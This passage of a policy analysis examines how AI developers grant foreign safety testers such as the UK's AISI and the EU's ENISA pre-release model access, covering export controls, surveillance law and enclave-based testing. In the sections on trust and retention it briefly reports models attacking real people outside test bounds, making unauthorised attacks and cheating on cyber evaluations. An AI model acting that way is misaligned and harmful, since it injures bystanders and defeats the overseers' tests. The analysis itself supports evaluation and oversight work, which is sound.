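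An American company with staff in Canada sued over the order on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, but the order no longer applies, so a court may never settle the question. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). BIS could presumably send another such letter at any time, and a foreign tester might lose access halfway through a test.

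### ENISA's access and AISI's exclusion

The June order delayed ENISA's access before it had begun. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview while ENISA went without it. On 1 July, the day after the controls ended, the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (MLex, 2026). Lifting the controls did not give ENISA access because Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about partners abroad.

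ENISA received access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners, Euronews reported. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA also had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesperson told reporters in the spring that the AI Office's new enforcement powers would secure access to Mythos if necessary. There is no sign that the Commission used those powers, and the same spokesperson credited ENISA's access to "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic.

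ENISA's case is an imperfect precedent for a safety tester. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* notes that ENISA may use the model only for defence. ENISA's access also began after Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release either. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations had access. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the government to give access to others at home and abroad. It did not explain why AISI had to wait. Around the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra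 before its public release.

### The request that American tests come first

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Nobody has published the request, and both companies declined to comment.

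An unnamed senior official told Politico that the administration wanted US review first to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The official also said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with Fable 5, which AISI and the US government both tested in the weeks before its launch. It is consistent with the testing of GPT-6 Astra only if American testers had finished before AISI began.

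It is also unclear whether the request explains the treatment of Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request, but the model came out more than three weeks before that story was published. Anthropic may have received the request earlier, or it may have acted on what it expected the government to want after June.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Neither President Trump's representatives nor the two developers immediately commented, according to The Straits Times. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed on 12 October that AISI would keep its pre-release access and said Britain had worked closely with the United States to preserve it. He was "very confident" about the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last. He warned that a country using someone else's technology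 must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

AISI has continued to work with at least one of the two companies. On 1 December it published cyber tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, though that does not prove that AISI had the model before the public did.

### Whether anyone cited surveillance law

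None of the public explanations for these decisions mentions the Investigatory Powers Act, section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act or any European surveillance law. Lutnick's letter came closest because it concerned foreign intelligence services, but it was about hostile states using the models, and nobody has reported that it mentioned what Britain or France could demand from a tester. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed AISI's exclusion on Britain's regulation of online speech, but he was not speaking for the government or a developer.

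The timing, more than the silence, suggests that British surveillance law was not the main American concern. The law did not change between 24 September and 12 October, but the American position did. If officials had worried mainly about GCHQ's access to AISI's files, they would have had the same reason to object in October. Someone may still have raised the laws in private, or Britain may have given assurances about them. Anthropic has never explained its decision on Mythos 5.1, so outsiders can't rule out either possibility.

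### Security first, or more testers

The case for letting the US government test first is strongest for a model like Mythos with its safeguards reduced. HSF Kramer cites a press report that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems. A delay of a few weeks would let owners of such systems fix the flaws before a foreign tester had transcripts showing how to exploit them.

This argument justifies a delay for every organisation that might hold such attacks, including American ones, so it does not explain why private companies in the United States should have Mythos 5.1 while an allied government's specialists wait. The official's remark about American companies suggests that national priority mattered as well as security. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so foreign institutes'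 reliance on early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called AISI's exclusion a "worrying precedent" and judged that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, excluding AISI removes the stronger of the two government teams while the developer could still fix the problems it found. American users would lose too, because the developer uses AISI's findings to fix problems for everyone.

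American developers could also lose business if foreign testers are excluded. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* concludes from the June order that the US government can restrict access to American models on its own, so Europe needs alternatives.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, argues that an institute relying on developers' voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. Such a British law would help against a reluctant developer, but it could not lift an American export ban. A developer subject to the ban would face penalties in Britain for refusing the tests and criminal penalties at home for allowing them, and might withdraw the model from the British market. An American developer could face the same conflict under the EU's AI Act.

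The security argument supports giving the US government a short head start, perhaps a week or two, when a model could attack unrepaired American systems, but not keeping AISI out until after the launch. During that time, AISI could start testing the version with full safeguards.

### What the unpublished framework leaves unknown

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists among the unanswered questions whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, The Information reported. Outsiders therefore cannot tell:

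- which models the framework covers, and whether a foreign tester can be a "trusted partner"
- whether developers have promised to wait for the American results, or only to provide early access
- what happens if the government's tests overrun the 30 days
- whether the October reversal changed the framework or only made an exception for AISI
- whether private evaluators abroad need the same permission.

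A developer that has joined the framework should know most of the answers. If it cites the framework when refusing a tester, the tester can reasonably ask whether the text forbids access or only delays it, even if the developer cannot show the document. If the developer is only guessing at what officials would prefer, it can ask them. A foreign government tester can also have its own ministers raise the matter in Washington, as Britain did. A private evaluator would probably have to rely on the developer to ask.

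### Chinese controls on Chinese developers

China also requires companies to get a licence before exporting technologies on its restricted list. In August 2020 the government added several AI technologies to the list, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. The list covers kinds of technology, whereas the American order of June 2026 named two models. It is not obvious that letting a foreign tester send prompts to a model would export anything on the list.

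A Chinese developer that refuses a tester for this reason should be able to name the listed technology and say whether it has applied for a licence. The controls, like Article 36 of the Data Security Law, matter mainly for unreleased models and documents describing how the developer trained them.

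## Which foreign testers developers have accepted, and the reasons given

Anthropic let AISI, a British government body, test an unreleased model before the US government had an agreement to do the same. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that the work would build on a pre-release test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the company had done with AISI earlier that year.

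The American agreements were not legally binding. They provided for the institute to have access to models before and after release, but it may not have tested any models by the day of signing.

### Agreements and tests

A signed agreement shows that a developer is willing to work with a tester, but not that the tester has received a model. Testing can also come before an agreement. AISI tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, while Britain signed broader public memoranda with the two companies only in February and July 2025. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2025, but that alone is no evidence that the institute has received an unreleased Claude model.

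Public exercises can also make it look as if developers give foreign testers more access than they do. In late 2024 a Singaporean regulator, IMDA, ran a challenge in which people from several Asian countries attacked four models, including Claude and Meta's Llama. Anyone could already use those models, so the developers took little risk by letting Singapore test them.

The table below lists foreign testers that have received models from American developers. It is incomplete because developers choose which testers to name and contracts can stop testers from disclosing their work. Meta, Microsoft and xAI are not in it but may also have used foreign testers. A dash means no reason specific to that model is known.

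| Tester | Developer and model | What the tester did or received | When | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Test before release | First half of 2024 | Outside testing is important for AI |
| AISI (UK) | OpenAI, o1 | Test before release, jointly with the US institute | Late 2024 | – |
| AISI (UK) | Google, Gemini 3 | Early access | November 2025 | To add to Google's own testing |
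| AISI (UK) | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Test of hacking ability | April 2026 | – |
| AISI (UK) | Anthropic, Fable 5 | Test of safeguards before release | By June 2026 | – |
| AISI (UK) | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Tests of alignment and of how easily its reasoning can be monitored | Mid-2026 | – |
| AISI (UK) | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | The same kinds of test, with access before release | By 3 September 2026 | – |
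| AISI (UK) | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Hacking tests before release, cyber safeguards off | 10–13 November 2026 | – |
| Apollo Research (founded in London) | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Tests for deliberate underperformance and for misalignment | Mid-2026 and September 2026 | – |
| Irregular (Israeli roots) | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Test of hacking ability | 2026 | – |
| AI Office (EU) | OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Offer of access for cyber defence | May 2026 | Security depends on trusted partners |
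| ENISA (EU) | Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Defensive use after release | September 2026 | – |

The entries for GPT-6 Astra come partly from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has separate sections on evaluations by AISI and Apollo. OpenAI lists the same two testers in its card for GPT-5.6. The last two entries are closer to early customer access than to safety testing, because the European bodies wanted the models mainly to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

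### Reasons for accepting and refusing

Developers mostly say they accept foreign testers because those testers find flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave this reason in their 2025 accounts of AISI's work on their safeguards. AISI likewise says that one of its two purposes is to help developers strengthen their security. These reasons concern the quality of the testing, and would apply equally to a skilled tester in another country.

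SecureBio, a non-profit in Massachusetts, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, 22 days before its release. SecureBio (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that an early version with the outer safety filters off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request on that test. A British or Israeli evaluator could have found the same flaw, so a developer that rejects evaluators because of their countries' laws risks missing such findings.

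OpenAI gave a more political reason for offering the European Commission access to its model in May 2026. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who handles the company's relations with governments, said that AI companies "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse) describes talks about access, while *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already sharing the model. The offer also put pressure on Anthropic, which had held four or five meetings with the Commission about Mythos without granting access.

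Developers say less about why they refuse testers than about why they accept them. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) notes that when Anthropic withheld the model from AISI in September 2026, it mentioned only its coordination with the US government. This suggests that the government played a part in the decision, but Anthropic did not say that officials had forbidden anything.

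Later that month, the White House's request that AISI wait for American tests reportedly also affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that the companies had launched all three on 22 September, two days before the request became public. AISI may therefore have already missed the chance to test them before release.

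### The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI's report of 1 December 2026 on two OpenAI models best shows what a developer will entrust to a foreign government. According to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. AISI therefore regained pre-release access to at least one company's models within about a month of Washington's change of position.

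The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it did not contain a weak path for the model to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and its fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

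AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. Four days before the launch, AISI, a British government body, had presumably recorded a model without those safeguards working out how to break into a well-defended network. The National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the network's design, and AISI could lawfully give the Centre the results.

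OpenAI went ahead with this test even though it rates both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its safety framework. If British law worried OpenAI enough to refuse AISI anything, this test would have been an obvious candidate. OpenAI may have negotiated unpublished limits on sharing, but in that case it handled the legal risk by contract and did not treat it as a reason to refuse.

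OpenAI also doesn't seem to reserve its least guarded models for Americans. SecureBio's access included a version with no biological safeguards, and AISI has had similar versions in the past. AISI's hacking test began 15 days after SecureBio received the model, which would fit a rule that Americans go first, but the two tests covered different dangers, and AISI could have had the model earlier for other work.

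There is no equivalent result for Anthropic. AISI expects to test other companies' models, which may show whether Anthropic gives it the same access.

### Chinese and European models in foreign hands

Foreign testers often need no permission to examine a Chinese model, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou. It downloaded the weights and ran most of its tests on its own servers. Earlier that year, several countries' institutes published a joint exercise using two downloadable models, Mistral Large from the French developer Mistral and Gemma 2 from Google.

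These tests provide little evidence of whether developers trust foreign testers, because the developers did not choose who tested their models. DeepSeek published its weights, which made the model available to CAISI and every other government. CAISI's test therefore does not show that a Chinese developer accepted an American tester despite Section 702.

It is unclear whether any Chinese or European developer has also given an unreleased model to an American or British tester. Such a developer could benefit from testing before release, because it cannot fix flaws in weights that people have already copied. But its home government might object, and a Chinese developer might need permission to send internal documents abroad if they are stored in China.

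Open-weight models are becoming a better substitute for access to the most advanced models. AISI found in 2025 that they were six to ten months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, and later estimated the gap at four to seven months. It cautions that they may not match the jump that came with Mythos Preview. Testers also learn nothing from open-weight models about stronger models that a Chinese company may be using internally.

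### When developers cite foreign law

Developers publicly cite foreign governments' legal powers, and the best-known statements concern China. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House for a national AI plan, OpenAI warned against building critical infrastructure on DeepSeek's models, saying the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate them and cause harm. OpenAI added that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to comply with demands for user data.

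OpenAI had a commercial reason to make this argument, since it was writing about a competitor's product in a document that asked for policies to help American AI companies. The point about user data also applies to a Chinese tester, which could have to hand over transcripts. The point about manipulation applies less well, because a tester that only sends prompts can't alter the model. Officials could perhaps still order it to leave a finding out of its report.

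Anthropic made a similar argument about compelled data sharing when it barred majority Chinese-owned customers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told American senators in May 2025 that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app, partly because of the risk that data would be stored in China.

A month later, a French Senate inquiry raised the same question about American law. It asked Anton Carniaux, a legal executive at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. He answered under oath that he could not. He was acknowledging the American authorities' power to obtain data, which a French developer might cite against an American evaluator, but he was speaking about Microsoft's cloud customers.

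None of these four statements is about a tester. Anthropic and American officials did not mention Section 702, the CLOUD Act or the Investigatory Powers Act when they explained the 2026 disputes. But a handful of prominent statements can't establish that no developer has ever cited one of those laws against a tester. A company would be more likely to do so in a private contract negotiation than in a press release.

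### What law, alliances and permission each predict

Three explanations could account for who gets access. Developers may refuse testers whose governments have broad powers to demand data. They may instead accept testers from allied countries and refuse those from rivals, regardless of those countries' surveillance laws. Or they may grant access only when their own government doesn't object.

| Tester's government | If the tester's law decides | If alliances decide | If the developer's government decides | What happened |
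|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Developers keep sensitive models from AISI, which can share with GCHQ without an order | Developers accept AISI | Access changes when Washington's position changes | AISI had access from 2024, missed Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| EU | Developers trust the AI Office more than AISI, because a treaty protects its files | The EU gets access about as easily as Britain | Access changes when Washington's position changes | OpenAI offered a model in May 2026; Anthropic gave ENISA one in September |
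| China | Developers refuse | Developers refuse | Developers refuse, unless Washington agrees | The record above includes no Chinese tester |

The breadth of surveillance law is a poor predictor of developers' decisions in the British cases. Parliament widened the Investigatory Powers Act in April 2024, and within about two months AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The press reported the notice to Apple in February 2025, and that September Anthropic and OpenAI published proud accounts of giving AISI unguarded models and details of their safeguards. Neither the amendment nor the notice changed AISI's own powers much, but if developers were watching British surveillance law closely, one might expect at least some hesitation.

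Differences in legal protection also don't explain which European tester got access first. AISI had Mythos in April 2026, while the AI Office, whose files have stronger legal protection, was still asking for it in May.

Someone who believes that the law matters could defend accepting Apollo on the grounds that Britain uses its powers with restraint and that judges review most of its surveillance. That defence is fair, because officials would need a warrant or an order to take anything from Apollo by force. It doesn't explain the acceptance of AISI, because no judge reviews a disclosure under section 19. A developer that relies on Britain's restraint is trusting the government's conduct more than the limits in its laws.

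Alliances explain developers' choices better than surveillance laws do. American developers would give a model without safeguards to a British body with close links to GCHQ, but probably not to a laboratory in Beijing. American and British signals intelligence agencies already share much of what they collect, so the US government may see little harm in GCHQ learning about an American model. This sharing could also help explain why Britain got Mythos before the EU, which has no comparable arrangement as an institution.

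Alliances do not fully explain which foreign testers gained access. Britain was an ally in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order covered every foreign person, and in September, when AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1. Alliances also do not easily explain why, in May 2026, one American company offered access to European institutions while another withheld it from the same institutions.

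The developer's own government accounts for most of the changes in access in 2026. Schaefer reports that the US government had opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds. By July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could have new models. AISI's access also recovered after the White House changed its mind.

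Even this explanation does not account for two releases in the first week of September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, while AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September. The tester and the American administration were the same in both cases. Officials may have objected only to Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic had relaxed that model's safeguards and restricted it to approved organisations. They may also have had more influence over Anthropic, which had clashed with the government over military uses of its models and had been under export controls in June. Or Anthropic may have been more cautious than OpenAI.

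American developers needed no licence to let AISI test their models in 2024, so permission also doesn't explain why they chose AISI over the institutes of other friendly countries. Where American officials did object, the objection alone doesn't show why. They could refuse permission because they distrust a foreign surveillance law, want to favour American organisations, or fear that attacks will leak.

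### Skill, staff and trust

Developers may have chosen AISI mainly for its skill. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), calls its testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body, and Stan cites Bloomberg, which described it as the best funded. A government is not a neutral judge of its own institute, but few others have published tests as demanding as Zero Energy.

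A developer with a few days before a launch has good reason to favour a tester that can start immediately and will probably find something. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, offered this explanation for Europe's exclusion from Mythos in May 2026. He suggested that Anthropic might want only the best testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy, and he called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with AISI's "proven track record". This was an outsider's interpretation, though AI Office officials had reportedly complained of too few staff.

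A loss of trust is a more plausible reason for the events of September than a lack of skill, because AISI was no less capable on 1 September than in August. In July, during one of AISI's tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

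No public statement connects the incident with Anthropic's decision or the White House's. Anthropic might reasonably have wanted AISI to improve its security before receiving a more powerful version, and the dates are consistent with this. AISI described its new security measures on 1 October, and the White House's change of position became public ten days later. But OpenAI gave AISI GPT-6 Astra within two months of the incident, so at least one developer did not think the incident disqualified AISI.

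Private evaluators have had accidents too. IT Pro reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that misconfigurations by Irregular caused incidents involving AI agents from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular still assessed GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, and concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that attackers could use the model to pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Developers seem willing to keep working with a tester after an accident if the tester's work is useful.

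Developers have also kept working with testers that publish unwelcome findings. On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Six weeks later AISI was testing that model's successor. This makes it less likely that developers raise legal or political objections to avoid criticism, although one company's behaviour in one autumn is weak evidence.

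### Why the cases settle so little

Eight of the twelve entries in the record are decisions by three American companies about a single institute, AISI, under the same British laws. Britain is also a close ally with the largest testing team and an early start, so AISI's acceptance could be due to any of those advantages. China has broad laws and is a rival of the United States, and the US government would almost certainly object to giving Chinese testers a model without safeguards. Each of these is a reason to expect a refusal, so a refusal would not show which of them was the cause.

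Missing entries are also hard to interpret. A country may be absent because developers refused its testers, because the testers never asked for access, or because they tested a model without saying so publicly. Companies like to announce cooperation but rarely refusals.

Two cases would be more informative. An evaluator in Bangalore faces laws about as broad as those in Beijing, but India has much better relations with Washington. If American developers gave that evaluator a model without safeguards, the breadth of the law would matter less than the relationship. Canada is a close ally whose intelligence service needs a judge's approval to demand records, and its institute is smaller than Britain's AISI. If Canada remained without access while Britain kept it, skill would look more important than either law or alliance. Both tests would require knowing whether the evaluator or institute had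 applied for access.

On current evidence, surveillance law explains very little about how American developers have treated British and European testers. It may well influence how they would treat a Chinese tester, but the public evidence can't separate its effect from that of rivalry between the US and Chinese governments.

A tester that is refused access can point to similar testers the developer has accepted. If a developer cites the Investigatory Powers Act to refuse a private evaluator in London but works with Apollo, the evaluator can ask how its own case differs. The developer may have a good reason, such as the evaluator's weaker security or foreign owner, but the Act itself doesn't explain the difference because it also applies to Apollo's London staff.

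## Arranging a test so that little can be demanded

A developer worried about a tester's government can often change the test instead of refusing the tester access. Officials can only demand what the tester has or can get, so they can't obtain a transcript from a tester who never stored it or use an access key that has expired.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends giving testers access for a limited time and letting them keep as little data as possible. The Google-supported report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators. It sorts the security risks into seven categories, such as model theft and stolen credentials, none of which is a lawful government demand. The same precautions still help with such demands, because testers who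 keep less data have less for officials to obtain with a court order, or for hackers to steal.

Limiting what a tester can do during the test usually weakens the test more than limiting what the tester keeps afterwards. Charnock and colleagues argue that prompting alone can't cover everything a model might be asked, and they cite research in which access to a model's internals exposed dangerous abilities that prompting had missed. Testers given one to three weeks often find only obvious weaknesses, because they don't have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A developer should therefore first reduce what the tester keeps, and shorten or simplify the test only if that isn't enough.

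The table compares seven arrangements by the four routes through which information could reach a tester's government: requests from officials elsewhere in the state, legal orders, covert collection, and pressure on staff. A developer can combine several arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it closes | What it leaves open | Cost to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | All four routes to the weights | All four routes to transcripts, notes and live access | Small for prompting, larger for studying the model's internals |
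| Short retention | All four routes to transcripts already deleted | All four routes during the test | Nobody can reread old results |
| Keys held by the developer | Requests, orders and hacking aimed at stored files | Whatever the tester is reading, and what staff remember | The tester needs the developer's help to reopen its evidence |
| Developer's premises | Requests, orders and hacking aimed at the tester's files | Questions to staff after they return | Fewer people, less time and less equipment |
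| Enclave that releases only scores | All four routes to the weights and answers | All four routes to the scores and the tester's questions | Nobody can read the answers |
| Cleared staff | Some pressure from other countries | Requests and orders from the tester's government, and hacking | Fewer specialists to choose from |
| Home-country tester | All four routes to transcripts through the foreign tester | The shared results, and the home government's own access | The foreign tester can't easily follow up, and must reveal its questions |

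### Servers, retention and encryption keys

Testing through the developer's own servers is already normal. The main weakness is the access key, which officials could use to query the model. The developer can issue a key that works only from named addresses and must be reapproved each morning. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that are disabled automatically, and Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), advises short-lived credentials that testers can quickly revoke. Daily approval would limit officials who secretly took over a tester's key to hours with the model instead of weeks. The developer could also watch for unusual requests, but tests for dangerous abilities consist largely of these, so the officials' requests might not stand out.

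Deletion helps only if it happens before a government demands the material. Destroying material after an order arrives is often a crime, so deletion should follow an automatic schedule from the start and should cover backups. Some laws limit what a tester can delete. A Chinese evaluator, for instance, would have to keep its network logs for six months.

AISI's incident in July 2026 shows the drawback of deleting transcripts early. AISI searched the transcripts afterwards and found that agents had acted against real people or organisations without permission in ten of the 122 runs. If it had deleted each transcript after scoring it, it would have struggled to establish how often this had happened. AISI now monitors its tests in real time, which should catch some problems earlier but can't replace rereading the transcripts. Instead of the tester keeping the full transcripts, the developer can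 keep them and let the tester consult them, provided the tester doesn't mind the developer seeing its questions.

If the tester has to keep some transcripts, it can encrypt them and leave the only key with the developer, whose system unlocks the files when the tester needs them. A cloud host ordered to hand over the files then can't produce readable copies, and neither can the tester unless the developer unlocks them.

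The European Data Protection Board considered a similar problem after *Schrems II*, when it advised companies on sending personal data to countries with broad surveillance laws. According to JD Supra's summary, the advice allows storage with an American provider if the American authorities can't get past the encryption, but recipients that must read the data are a harder case. A tester has to read the model's answers, so encryption with keys held by the developer protects the tester's files only when the tester isn't reading them.

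The arrangement also lets a developer lock a tester out of evidence of an embarrassing flaw. The tester can guard against this by finishing its report before it gives up its copy of the key.

### Visits and cleared staff

Testers who work at the developer's office, on its machines, can leave with only an approved summary. Their government would have to question them to learn more. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use supervised reading rooms, escorts and staff screening for such visits. A visit can also allow a deeper test, because the developer may let visitors study the model's internal activity, which it would never send abroad.

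But a small team visiting for a week can't bring everything it needs. AISI would struggle to install Zero Energy, its simulated company network, at OpenAI in that time, and doing so would show the developer how the test works. The testers also lose some independence if the developer must approve every page they take away. A visit doesn't avoid a ban by the developer's home government either, because American export controls also apply to foreigners inside the United States.

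Security clearance means that a government has checked someone's background, often including finances and foreign contacts. Clearance makes another country less likely to be able to recruit or pressure that person, but it offers no protection against a legal order and may strengthen the person's ties to the government that granted it. A developer worried about GCHQ therefore gains little from learning that a British tester's staff all have British clearance. The developer would do better to ask for a small, named team with no current intelligence duties, though this may exclude some of the best computer security specialists.

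### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave keeps data encrypted in a computer's memory during processing, so even the company that owns the machine can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software inside, which outsiders can compare with the fingerprint of the software they agreed to run.

AISI took part in an early trial in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It was a rehearsal that used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a biology dataset in place of secret material. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes. Transferring the files and running the computation took just over one minute of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

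In August 2026 Google announced the first such tests of a proprietary model. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that Google had already released. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the general procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave on a cloud machine. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
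2. Both parties check the signed fingerprint.
3. The developer uploads the model, and the tester uploads its questions and scoring code.
4. Each reviews the other's code. Either may hide trade secrets in its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions that can't send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they have chosen.

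The trial's main purpose was to stop test questions from leaking into a model's training. To prevent this, Google had previously relied on contracts and on not logging the questions, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The trial therefore did little to keep the model's answers from a tester's government. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers, so officials could have demanded any that AVERI kept, just as they could after a test through an API.

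Hiding the questions from the developer also creates a new risk, because the developer would not be able to tell if officials forced a tester to add questions from the officials to the batch. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

Scoring the answers inside the enclave and releasing only totals would solve both problems. Officials might learn that a model had completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks, but not how it did so. But testers often need to read the answers to interpret a score. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a total might include tasks that a model completed by cheating.

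A compromise is to let testers see a little more under supervision. Tinfoil (2026), a company that provides enclave services, describes such a design by the think tank Pour Demain. Testers can study some of a model's internal activity inside an enclave, while controls restrict and monitor what leaves it.

Some weaknesses of Google's trial mainly affected the testers. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and both testers relied on Google's services to sign and verify the fingerprint. Mistakes in building an enclave are a greater concern for developers. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in a system built on enclaves, eight of them severe. One would have let a malicious insider at Meta load harmful code after the system had taken its fingerprint.

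Using an enclave also requires trust in the companies that make and run the hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a proposal for running safety tests in enclaves, assumes that the hardware's maker is trustworthy. In the Google trial, the cloud provider and both chipmakers, Intel and Nvidia, were American. A French developer worried about American law would be relying on companies that are all subject to it, although breaking into an enclave would take much more than an ordinary demand for records.

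Model size is another obstacle, because Google's trial used one Nvidia chip and the most advanced models need many. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the output of an enclave on a single chip might tell auditors too little about such a model. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, but developers can't yet rely on an enclave to test their largest unreleased models.

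### A tester in the developer's own country

A foreign tester can have a tester in the developer's country run its tests and return the results. For example, CAISI could run AISI's tests on an OpenAI model, and the transcripts would stay in the United States.

The British and American institutes already have some of the necessary arrangements. In April 2024 they agreed to test models together and share access to them, according to AISI. They jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet later that year, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in 2026. Because both institutes took part, these tests don't show how well testing works when one institute has to stay outside. AISI has published its testing software, Inspect, which would make it easier for a partner to run AISI's tests.

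A foreign tester may be unable to share its best questions. AISI pointed out in 2024 that government testers can draw on national security information, some of which they may have to keep from other states. The foreign tester also can't follow up on a surprising answer unless its partner agrees to run the new question.

Governments may also give the results less weight. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, observes that governments don't want to depend on classified assessments from the United States. But a country with no access may prefer shared results to none. Britain's technology secretary said in April 2026 that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

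### What contracts can do

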